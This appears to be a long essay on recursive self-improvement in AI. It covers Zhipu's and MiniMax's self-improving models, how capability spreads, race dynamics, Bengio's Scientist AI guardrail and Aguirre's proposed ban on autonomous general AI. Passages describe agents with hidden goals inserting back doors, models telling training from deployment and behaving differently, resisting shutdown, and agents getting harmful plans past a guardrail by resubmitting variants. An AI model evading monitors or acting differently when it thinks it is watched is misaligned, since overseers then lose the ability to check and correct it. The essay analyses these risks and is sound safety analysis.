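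Tang said that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest loop, in which a model improves the system that runs it, already existed. People set the goals, build the feedback tools and review every high-risk change. The threefold gain started from the first version on unfamiliar hardware with immature software, which probably left a lot of waste to remove. The gain still matters to a developer short of chips, because tripling throughput is like having three times as many chips for the same job, and reinforcement learning requires models to generate vast numbers of attempts.

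Zhipu raised 33.5 billion yuan the week before Tang's announcement, and it earmarked 60 per cent of this, close to $3 billion, for recursive self-improvement. It plans to train each generation of GLM in environments that the previous one built, with models also producing the data and maintaining the infrastructure. Tang believes that every task an agent completes can become a training ground for its successor, according to 吕 (2026) in *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现*. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that he regards self-improvement as both a critical path to general AI and a source of new risks for human oversight.

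Another Chinese company, MiniMax, calls M2.7 its first model to participate deeply in its own development. A researcher on the reinforcement-learning team discusses an idea with an agent, which then reviews the literature, prepares the data, starts and monitors the experiment, and fixes the code when something breaks. The researcher returns for the important decisions. MiniMax estimates that M2.7 handles 30 to 50 per cent of this workflow. If that were a share of the working time, and the agent's part took no time, the team would be 1.4 to 2 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The real gain must be smaller, since training runs take as long as before.

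MiniMax also let M2.7 work unattended on a scaffold for more than 100 rounds. The model analysed failures, changed the code, ran tests and decided whether to keep each change. Its changes included better settings for sampling the model's output and a check for agents stuck in a loop. Scores on the company's internal tests rose by 30 per cent. MiniMax doesn't report a score on tests that M2.7 hadn't used to choose its changes, so part of the gain may be luck, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

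MiniMax entered M2.7 in 22 machine-learning competitions, each small enough to run on one graphics processor, and gave it three 24-hour attempts. On average, it won medals in 66.6 per cent of the competitions, compared with 75.7 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. So a model whose weights MiniMax offers for download came within ten points of the best closed models at small-scale AI research.

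The company expects self-improvement to move gradually towards full autonomy, with no people involved in data, training or evaluation, and presents this as a goal. OpenAI's safety policy, by contrast, treats fully automated AI research as a critical risk and calls for halting further development until suitable safeguards exist.

### A roadmap and new companies

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* gives the rising cost of developing advanced models as one motive. The roadmap grades systems by how much of the improvement process they control (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

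| Level | What the AI controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finding its own weaknesses and choosing how to fix them |
| 3 | What it learns next |
| 4 | How it adapts once in use |
| 5 | The improvement process itself |

The researchers classified 491 papers on this scale and put 75.4 per cent at the first two levels and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at the fifth. Systems near the top of the scale can still be narrow or under human control. The extended version of autoresearch, which rewrites its own search method, would presumably rank there, but it only tunes a tiny model. Even at Level 5, the roadmap allows people to set the objectives, protect the tests and veto a release. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the roadmap also separates structural recursion from effective recursion, so a system may have the form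 of a self-improving loop without producing lasting gains.

By late November the evidence for such gains was still partial. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reviews two kinds of self-improvement. Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds and pass the changes on were fairly common by then, while models that edit their own weights were experimental. In one experiment, a model with 27 billion parameters improved over eight successive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems. Smaller models put through the same procedure either didn't improve or got worse.

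Investors have funded self-improving AI without waiting for better evidence. Start-ups devoted to it raised more than $3 billion in the six months to mid-October, according to Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026). Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean co-founded after leaving Google DeepMind, raised $1 billion. Recursive Superintelligence, whose eight founders include former Meta research director Yuandong Tian, was valued by investors at nearly $4.7 billion before it had shown a result that outsiders could check. None of these companies had built an AI system that could develop its successor without human help. Later in October, *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported Recursive Superintelligence's first step, a coding model small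 enough for a laptop.

### How the capacity spreads

Publishing a model's weights spreads the most capability at once. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download, run and sell it without geographic restrictions, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*. Its predecessor, GLM-5.1, has 754 billion parameters, which at one byte each make a 754-gigabyte file. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second can copy that file in under two hours, and about ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it. The developer can't recall the file after releasing it, whatever later tests show about the model.

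The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and in late 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. It may be wider on long research tasks than on short tests. The Decoder describes a trial in which models optimised code for graphics processors. The open-weight GLM-5.1 kept making progress for much longer than GLM-5 had, but the closed Opus 4.6 reached a 4.2-fold speedup and was still improving when the trial ended. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that the leading companies use internally.

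The lag could grow even if nobody's skills decline. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader and both are progressing at the same rate. If the leader then doubles its rate, as METR estimates Anthropic has done, and the follower doesn't, the leader makes 24 months of progress in a year, measured at the old rate, while the follower makes 12. The follower ends the year 15 months behind by that measure. Whether this happens depends on how soon the follower gets equally good research agents, and open weights let it get them sooner.

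Methods spread through papers and shared code. Zhipu's agent used ideas from public programs to make one piece of code 1.71 times as fast. It also found a rounding error that grew with the length of the text, and Zhipu contributed the fix to a public library, where competitors can use it. Developers who publish nothing benefit from this sharing too.

A developer can also train on a rival's outputs. The distillation of DeepSeek-R1 shows how cheaply this can be done when the model's owner permits it. Without permission, the developer can pose as an ordinary customer. Anthropic has made this harder by having Fable 5 refuse requests related to distillation and give weaker answers about building advanced AI. But a company that sells access to a model that gives good answers can't easily prevent customers from training on them.

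The remaining channels are staff departures and theft. Researchers who leave a company may not take its code, but they remember which ideas failed, which papers seldom report. The founders of the new companies came largely from Google DeepMind and Meta. Someone who stole a closed model could use it like an open-weight one, without paying for any of the original training, but would have to hide where it came from.

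### What is harder to copy

None of these channels supplies a large cluster. Ten chips can run a capable research agent, but the agent's ideas still need testing. Huxiu cites a study in which checking the results made up between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the cost of self-improvement. On those figures, generating ideas for free would reduce the total cost by at most about a quarter. A small developer with an excellent open model therefore has a good research agent but seldom has enough computing power to test its ideas. Conitzer points out, however, that a few important algorithmic improvements might let a system train a larger one on the computing power it already has.

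Private data are difficult to obtain because much of them comes from people using the model. Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously on two public platforms, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. A developer with few customers cannot see where its model fails across such a range of requests. It can generate tasks instead, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, but it has to guess what people will ask for.

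Experience with large systems has been the slowest to spread. Zhipu's engineers had to work with limited memory, slow connections between chips, missing software and often inadequate documentation. Even OpenAI, with far more practice than most, reportedly struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. Zhipu's feedback tools may help this experience spread faster. They put part of an experienced engineer's knowledge, such as when to time a single component instead of testing the whole system, into software that an agent can call. If developers publish such tools, their experience will become much easier to copy.

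### Twenty developers

Suppose that 20 developers each have a probability of 0.1 of building a strong agent over some period, and that their chances are independent. The probability that none succeeds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If one of the twenty developers gives up, the figure falls only to 86 per cent, and if five do, it is still 79 per cent. It falls to 10 per cent only if nineteen stop. The claim that restraint by a few developers is useless rests on this arithmetic.

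This result depends heavily on assuming that all the developers are equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that three leaders each have a 50 per cent chance and the other 17 developers each have a 1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 89 per cent, almost the same as before, but it falls to 16 per cent if the three leaders stop. The evidence on computing power suggests that the real distribution is closer to this one, at least for now. If the leaders' open models and published methods have already raised the others' chances from 1 to 5 per cent each, there is still a 58 per cent chance that one of them succeeds after the leaders stop.

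The developers' outcomes are probably not independent either. In the figures below, each developer has an average probability of 0.1, and only the correlation between their outcomes varies.

| Link between the 20 developers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| A shared rule has an even chance of working; each developer's probability is 0.01 if it works and 0.19 if it doesn't | 58% |
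| One supplier or one missing discovery decides the outcome for all of them | 10% |

Developers are linked through their suppliers. Many buy chips from the same few manufacturers, and those that rent their research agents depend on the companies that sell them. Google and Nvidia have also invested in the self-improvement start-ups. Some of these links are weakening. Zhipu's cluster of Chinese chips reduces its dependence on Nvidia, and a developer that runs an open-weight model does not need permission from Anthropic or OpenAI.

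A high cost of entry reduces the number of developers. If only three can afford the necessary training runs, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 per cent. Cheaper training would allow more developers to try, while limits on large clusters would exclude some, provided that the limits covered every country with the chips to build such clusters.

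On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The rules would apply to all Chinese developers. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and gives open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

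As written, the draft would leave the main channels open. GLM-5.2 is already public, and foreign developers could still train on the outputs of Chinese models they access over the internet. The controls would mostly affect unpublished methods and models that a company installs abroad. They would not stop a Chinese company from building a strong agent at home. But a licensing system lets the government block future open-weight releases, which no single developer could do by restricting its own.

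Developers' expectations of one another also link their decisions. Conitzer models two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer gains 1 by starting, and each start causes both developers expected damage of r. He compares the case where the damage from two starts adds up with the case where a second start adds no danger, because self-improving AI is either disastrous or harmless regardless of who builds it.

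| A developer's choice | Payoff if the other starts | Payoff if the other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Start, damage adds up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Abstain, damage adds up | −r | 0 |
| Start, no extra damage | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Abstain, no extra damage | −r | 0 |

When the damage from each start adds up, a developer gets 1 − r more by starting than by abstaining, whatever the other developer does. If r is 0.75, both start and each gets −0.5, although each would have got 0 if neither had started. If r is 1.5, a developer does better to abstain even if its rival starts. When a second start adds no danger and r is still 1.5, a developer whose rival starts gets −0.5 by starting too and −1.5 by abstaining, so it starts. If its rival abstains, it does better to abstain too.

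Conitzer compares developers to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other might as well do the same, but neither would light any if they could rely on the other not to. He thinks the real situation lies between his two cases, and suggests that developers may be heading for the worse outcome largely out of habit, because they always pushed ahead when the stakes were lower. In the second case, a developer that believes the 88 per cent figure has a reason to build the agent itself, even if it would have preferred that nobody did.

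## Scientist AI, a predictor meant to check or replace agents

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, proposes building a very capable AI that explains and predicts but has no goals, and using it to make agents less dangerous. He offers it as another option for developers who expect rivals to build strong agents and otherwise seem able only to join them or fall behind. He calls it Scientist AI, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan.

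In their account, agency has three ingredients: intelligence, goals and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, with no goals and little ability to do anything except answer questions.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. Scientists could use it to speed up research, for example in medicine. Companies could use it as a guardrail that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. AI researchers could use it to help build smarter systems, including superintelligent ones, with less risk than if agents helped them.

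In his plan to build smarter systems, Bengio accepts much of the deferral argument. He expects people to use tools to build successors, and he wants to change which successors they build. He is trying to make the fifth premise false, so that the resulting agents don't carry the original risk. Researchers would ask the predictor whether anyone can make a superintelligent agent reliably safe and, if so, how. An agent with hidden goals might answer by proposing code with an undetectable back door, whereas a system without goals has no reason to. Karnofsky hoped for much the same help from his tool in 2012, but he assumed the tool would have no goals, while Bengio tries to show how training could produce such a system.

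### From a press release to a probability

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in detail. Imagine that the director of the cancer institute has a finished Scientist AI and asks whether a certain modified virus kills pancreatic tumour cells. (The virus and the numbers about it are invented.)

The design starts with the training data. A language model that trains on a company's press release about the virus learns to write like a press release. Scientist AI would instead train on a record such as "The company stated in March 2025 that the virus kills tumour cells", with its source and place of publication. This record is true even if the company is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the conversion contextualisation. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as facts, and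 everything else enters as something somebody said. In one of their examples, the predictor learns that the Flat Earth Society described the Earth as constantly accelerating upwards, and it can still conclude that the society is mistaken. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes the true statement that a particular person said hello.

The predictor then has to explain the records. One possible explanation for the press release is that the virus really does kill tumour cells, and the design requires training to consider this possibility whenever somebody has made the claim. Otherwise the predictor might learn only what people tend to say. If the virus had a 30 per cent chance of working before the announcement, and the company would announce success with probability 0.9 if it worked and 0.6 if it didn't, Bayes' rule gives

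P(works | announcement) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

The press release raised the probability that the virus works only from 30 to 39 per cent, because companies often announce success whether or not a product works. A laboratory measurement that is eight times as likely if the virus works as if it doesn't would then raise the probability to 84 per cent.

Updating on all the data in this way gives the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for every statement people might ask about, so a neural network approximates it. The network outputs Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability of a statement y in a context x. Training minimises a score that reaches zero only when Q matches the posterior on every question.

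Q can answer the director immediately, or it can use a second model, the Explainer, which suggests other statements that bear on the question. One might be that the virus binds to a protein on these tumour cells. If Q gives that statement a probability of 0.7, and puts the chance that the virus works at 0.96 if it binds and 0.56 if it doesn't, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.84. The director can see the final number and the statement about the protein, which the staff can then investigate.

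Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the evidence and not on their effects, though they can still be wrong. It also avoids some problems with predictors that write future papers, because it estimates whether a claim is true instead of guessing what some author, possibly a misaligned AI, would write.

### Training without a stake in the result

Developers usually train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, which rewards answers for their effect on people. In the design for Scientist AI, training may never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause. The data stay fixed throughout a training run. If the institute tries the virus because of the 84 per cent estimate, the outcome can't be used to adjust the current predictor, only added to the data for a later one.

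The rule even forbids developers from choosing between two saved versions based on their accuracy in use. A version whose forecasts made people behave more predictably would score higher, so developers would unintentionally select for influence.

Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically, as consequence-invariance. It swaps futures that looked equally likely in advance and requires the training process to treat the swapped versions alike. In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor that obeys the symmetry can't steer the number to +10 from every position, because any pull towards +10 on one side of zero must have a mirror image towards −10 on the other. But it could steer the number to zero, which is its own mirror image, and they acknowledge this gap. The requirement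 applies to the training process and not to each predictor along the way, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

Forecasts that can change the events they predict need separate treatment. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle earned its reward only when nobody read the answer. Scientist AI would learn to predict what happens if it releases a particular answer, and the code around it would look for an answer that stays correct after its release. There may be several such answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will probably fail could cause a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that the bank is sound could persuade customers to leave their money there. The code would then choose by a written rule that people can audit, such as taking the answer with the lowest predicted harm.

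A predictor might still acquire a goal by accident. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that this is unlikely because training favours short explanations. Each extra bit in a theory halves its initial probability, so a theory with 10 bits of hidden instructions starts out 1,024 times less likely than the same theory without them. A network with limited computing power would also predict less accurately if it used some of that power to pursue a hidden goal. They added that this threat needs more research, and it does, because the argument assumes that training finds something close to the Bayesian posterior.

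### The guardrail

Ordinary code, again called a scaffold, decides whether the director sees the 84 per cent. Its designers choose a harmful event H, which in this case might be an epidemic from an engineered virus. The scaffold asks the predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer and how likely H is if it withholds it, and then compares the two:

excess harm = logit Q(H | answer released) − logit Q(H | answer withheld)

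Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the scaffold prints "no prediction" instead of the answer.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of an epidemic is 1 in 100,000 if the scaffold withholds the answer. Telling the director that the virus probably kills tumour cells might raise the chance to 1.2 in 100,000, an excess of about 0.18, so the scaffold releases the answer. Explaining how to make the virus spread through the air might raise it to 3 in 100,000, an excess of about 1.1, so the scaffold withholds the answer. Using odds makes the guardrail sensitive to a tripling of the risk even when the risk is tiny.

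The same calculation can check an agent's proposed action. Because safety rules written in ordinary language are vague, Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor consider every plausible reading of a rule. It would block the action if the probability of breaking the rule under any one reading exceeded a threshold. This should work where refusing is the safe choice, but if the agent runs an ambulance service, blocking its actions can kill people, so the designers need some other fallback.

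Limiting the effect of each answer doesn't limit the total effect of many answers. Fifty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds would all be allowed, but together they could raise the odds of an epidemic by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 675. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest an overall risk budget, with each release using part of it, but they leave the details to future work.

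Choosing H is also difficult. They concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think theirs can be imperfect because training never optimises the predictor against it. That seems right for a predictor answering questions, but less so for a guardrail around a capable agent, because the agent looks for actions that succeed, and those actions have to pass the guardrail. If the guardrail has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each version of a harmful plan, an agent that submits 300 versions has about a 95 per cent chance of getting one through, even if it doesn't intend to deceive.

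### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could approve its own dangerous answers. The central theorem of the 2026 work is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than an acceptable amount, compared with a system that never answers.

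Some predictors are closer to the posterior than others. Bengio and colleagues sort all the possible ones into narrow bands, each containing predictors with nearly the same training score. They then prove that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

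The proof adds up the bands and substitutes the two limits, which takes only a few lines. The result is useful only if R and C are small, and the argument that they are small is informal.

The argument about R is that serious harm needs many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users. To cause H, the guardrail might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 people. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument about C is that training contains no information about which predictors would cause H, so it could favour the dangerous ones only by coincidence.

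The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the case for a small R requires that mistakes seldom occur together, and mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor with the single false belief that flattery is harmless could approve all 10,000 replies. If one predictor in a hundred held that belief, R would be at least 0.01, and with C at 1,000 the theorem's upper bound on the probability would be 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bengio and colleagues reply that a broad error of this kind would conflict with other evidence and so worsen the training score. That is reasonable where there is plenty of evidence about flattery, but much weaker where there is little. If the evidence is so thin that the ideal posterior would contain the same mistake, the predictor doesn't qualify as dangerous under the theorem, because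 the theorem defines danger by the posterior's estimates.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Generating random networks and counting the dangerous ones wouldn't work for the bands that matter, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

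Readers who doubt the claim about C can use a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and it is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the same guardrail. This result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or how the predictor behaves with less.

### The step that nobody has specified

The whole argument also relies on contextualisation, for which Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no algorithm. Someone would have to build a program that separates measurements from claims about measurements in an enormous amount of text. A table of results in a medical journal could be either, and a fraudulent table looks the same as an honest one. The design treats doubtful cases as claims, which is the safe choice. But if nearly everything becomes a claim, the predictor has few facts for testing what people say, particularly in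 subjects such as politics or psychology. Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning of "X is true" to carry over to these subjects from fields with more measurements, and they list this among the assumptions that still need testing.

The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because such models have learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to repeat the most expensive stage of development. Bengio and colleagues argue that training on the new data loses nothing, because a good Scientist AI could in principle reproduce a language model's predictions of the next word. Nobody has yet shown that it would be as capable as a language model in practice with the same amount of computing.

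### Can a predictor keep up with agents?

If Gwern is right that agents learn better by choosing what to do next, a predictor that only studies fixed data would fall behind agents, and users would stop using it. Bengio and colleagues reply that someone or something has to act, but it need not be the predictor. The scaffold can follow explicit rules to search databases, run simulations and execute code, then give the results to the predictor as context.

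They had already described in 2025 how such a system could choose experiments. The predictor considers several theories and calculates how much each possible experiment would reduce its uncertainty about which is right. With two equally likely theories about how the virus works, the uncertainty is 1 bit. An experiment does not reduce it if both theories predict that the cells will die half the time. If the first theory predicts that they will die 90 per cent of the time and the second predicts 10 per cent, the experiment reduces the uncertainty to an average of 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. A separate model learns to propose experiments with a high expected gain, using outcomes that the predictor has simulated. People carry out the experiments after the guardrail has approved them.

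This answers part of Gwern's case, since an experiment chooser of this kind needs no lasting goals. But the design still rules out the reinforcement learning that helped make Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 good at using tools. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor on its own interactions in this way would bring back the pressures they want to avoid. Scientist AI may therefore be better at judging a long piece of work than at doing one.

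How much this handicap matters depends on the use. A guardrail needs only to predict harm well, because it competes with other guardrails, not with the agents it checks. In medicine, where a trial takes months, taking longer to choose an experiment adds little to the total time. In AI research the handicap could be permanent, because an agent that learns from thousands of training runs keeps getting better at choosing the next one.

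### An agent made from the predictor

The theorem concerns dangers that arise within the predictor. Bengio and colleagues write that its guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system". Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that uses the predictor as a component.

Bengio and colleagues explained in 2025 how someone could turn the predictor into an agent. The user asks the predictor what to do to achieve a goal, does it, reports what happened and asks again. This is almost the same loop as Tallinn's master program. A guardrail would block many of the requests, but it is part of the scaffold, and anyone with a copy of the predictor can write another scaffold without it. The design keeps agency out of the trained network and puts it in ordinary code so that people can inspect it, but that code is also the easiest part to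 replace.

A good Scientist AI may offer another route to agents. If it can reproduce next-word prediction, its owner has the equivalent of a base model, which developers already know how to turn into an agent. Publishing its weights would then be about as risky as publishing those of any equally capable base model.

Other developers could ignore Scientist AI and its guardrail. Some would do so to save money, since a guardrail that wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand would interrupt about 63 per cent of jobs that take a thousand actions. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have a technical solution. They call for laws and for security measures around the predictor, and they regard global coordination as the only way out of a race in which each competitor gains by taking more risk. They hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits from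 a system that isn't an agent. BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reports Bengio's call for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls.

They also doubt that laws and treaties would stop everyone, which is one reason they want help with safe superintelligent agents. Such an agent might be necessary to defend people against a rogue one. They therefore allow for eventually building a strong agent, but want a trustworthy adviser to be available before anyone does.

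A company with two designs for an agent could ask the predictor how likely each is to resist shutdown within a year, and build the safer one or neither. It could also build the agent around the predictor. A scaffold would suggest actions, the predictor would estimate what they would lead to, and a guardrail would veto the worst. Bengio and colleagues suspect that this would allow stronger guarantees than a guardrail around someone else's agent, which might be hiding its goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the predictor as a direction of LawZero's current research.

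Knowing which designs resist shutdown is as useful to a developer who wants such an agent as to one who wants to avoid building it. An honest predictor without a guardrail would give both the same answer. Scientist AI could therefore make a careful developer's successor much safer while doing little about a careless developer's, and it might even speed up the careless developer's work.

### What LawZero has so far

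LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI. Two months later, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). That is a lot for a safety project, though far less than Zhipu alone has set aside for self-improving AI.

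The published results are still mostly theory. Neither the 2026 safety paper nor LawZero's research page reports measurements from a trained Scientist AI. The page does describe an experiment on ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model read several sentences, the researchers disturbed its internal signals at one of them, either by switching some signals off or by adding random noise. When asked, the models could often identify that sentence with perfect accuracy, and they could learn from examples to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

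Developers have used dropout, the switching-off method, during training, and they sometimes add noise when a model is in use. A model that can tell dropout from noise might therefore be able to work out whether it is being trained, and behave accordingly. This is a reason to be wary of agents that behave well in tests, but it is not evidence about whether Scientist AI works. As an early test, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model with their method and comparing its accuracy and safety with the original's.

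LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant reports that their first job will be to monitor other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini, and block harmful actions. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that could be added to existing models, and mentions the AI company Cohere as a possible partner.

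The 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails in the short term and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. If the 2027 guardrail is an adapted language model, the theorem won't apply to it, although it might still catch many dangerous actions. A 2027 release would also come late in the window, since Anthropic, one of the companies whose models LawZero wants to check, already relies on agents for most of its code.

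## A proposal to ban autonomous general AI and keep tools

Bengio and colleagues doubt that laws would stop everyone from building strong agents. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the technology-risk non-profit Future of Life Institute, has more faith in laws, provided they control AI chips. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes banning AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and argues for building tools instead. If the ban held, the deferral argument would fail because its fourth premise, that nothing stops people from building agents in time, would be false.

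In Aguirre's scheme, a system has strong autonomy if it can do many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks nobody trained the system for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at what the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of work. A driverless car is autonomous but not general, while GPT-4, by his account, was general but neither autonomous nor expert. Only people now combine all three properties, and he thinks a machine that did so could replace them and escape their control. His proposed rules get stricter with each property a system has.

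| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | No requirements | Depends on the risk; possibly a safety case (an argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm, and an off-switch that nobody can remove |
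| All three, and above either limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The fourth row is effectively a ban, because nobody can yet give such a guarantee for that kind of system. The restriction in the fifth row would last until an international agreement lifted it.

### Chips, damages and licences

Aguirre would limit training to 10²⁷ operations (single additions or multiplications), more than any model had used when he wrote. He would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second. He estimates that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to write as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would allow roughly 33,000 copies working together at that speed.

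A company couldn't stay under the training limit by dividing the work between models. If it distilled a small model from a large one, the small model's total would include the large one's training. If another model wrote the training data, that model's computing would count too, and so on back to the last point where a person made a significant change.

The limits would be enforceable because few companies make advanced chips and a chip can carry a secret key for signing messages. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within about 300 kilometres of the sender. A regulator could also license a chip for a fixed number of operations, after which it would stop until the regulator renewed the licence. Phone makers already use similar hardware to lock stolen phones.

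Developers of systems strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if nobody proved carelessness. In the example used earlier for Gwern's proof, the owner built the agent because other people bore most of the possible damage. Under strict liability the owner bears all of it, so the agent is worth only 70 and the tool, at 100, is the better choice. But a company that would be bankrupt after paying 1,000 expects to lose only 10 from the 1 per cent risk of damage, so the agent, which earns 120, is worth 110 to it, more than the tool. Aguirre also expects fines to mean little to large companies, so he adds personal liability for executives, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He thinks legislators could introduce liability quickly, but that licensing is necessary in the long run.

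### AlphaFold, a coding agent and an AI researcher

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is expert at one thing and takes no actions, so Aguirre's rules would require nothing before training. It used about 1/100,000 as much computing as GPT-4, or about one five-millionth of the proposed limit. But Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were also narrow and passive.

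His examples of permitted tools include advanced coding assistants and "competent but narrow and controllable agents". A coding agent of late 2026 is hardly narrow, because the model inside it can also draft a contract or review medical papers. It programs at an expert level and can work for days. On a plain reading, it is strong in all three properties, so its developer would have needed government approval before training it. A regulator could avoid banning such a widely used product by deciding that human review of the finished code counts as significant oversight, but the same reasoning would also permit much more dangerous systems.

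The properties are also hard to separate, and Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one tends to raise the others. Aguirre notes that a worker who gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step task only about half the time. At 99.9 per cent, the same worker could finish a task of nearly 700 steps about half the time. A developer who improves only a model's accuracy therefore also makes it more autonomous.

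An automated AI researcher is even harder to classify. Its developer could call it narrow because it does one job, but that job includes programming, statistics, reading and writing. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed about whether a system that did this job well would be good at almost everything else. Aguirre would separately ban systems that can improve themselves autonomously. That ban covers an AI researcher that trains its own successor unaided, but it is unclear whether it covers one whose manager approves each version.

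The tiers also classify a system by what it can do, while much of the danger from an AI that does AI research is in what it builds. Aguirre's rule for counting computation partly addresses this. It includes experiments in a new model's total, except for trials that people discard on their own judgement. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments of 10²³ operations each and trains the best design with another 5 × 10²⁵. If a person picks the best design, the new model's total is about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but if the agent picks it, the total is about 1.5 × 10²⁶, three times as much. This gives companies a reason to keep people choosing, or at least to have someone approve the agent's choice without reviewing it.

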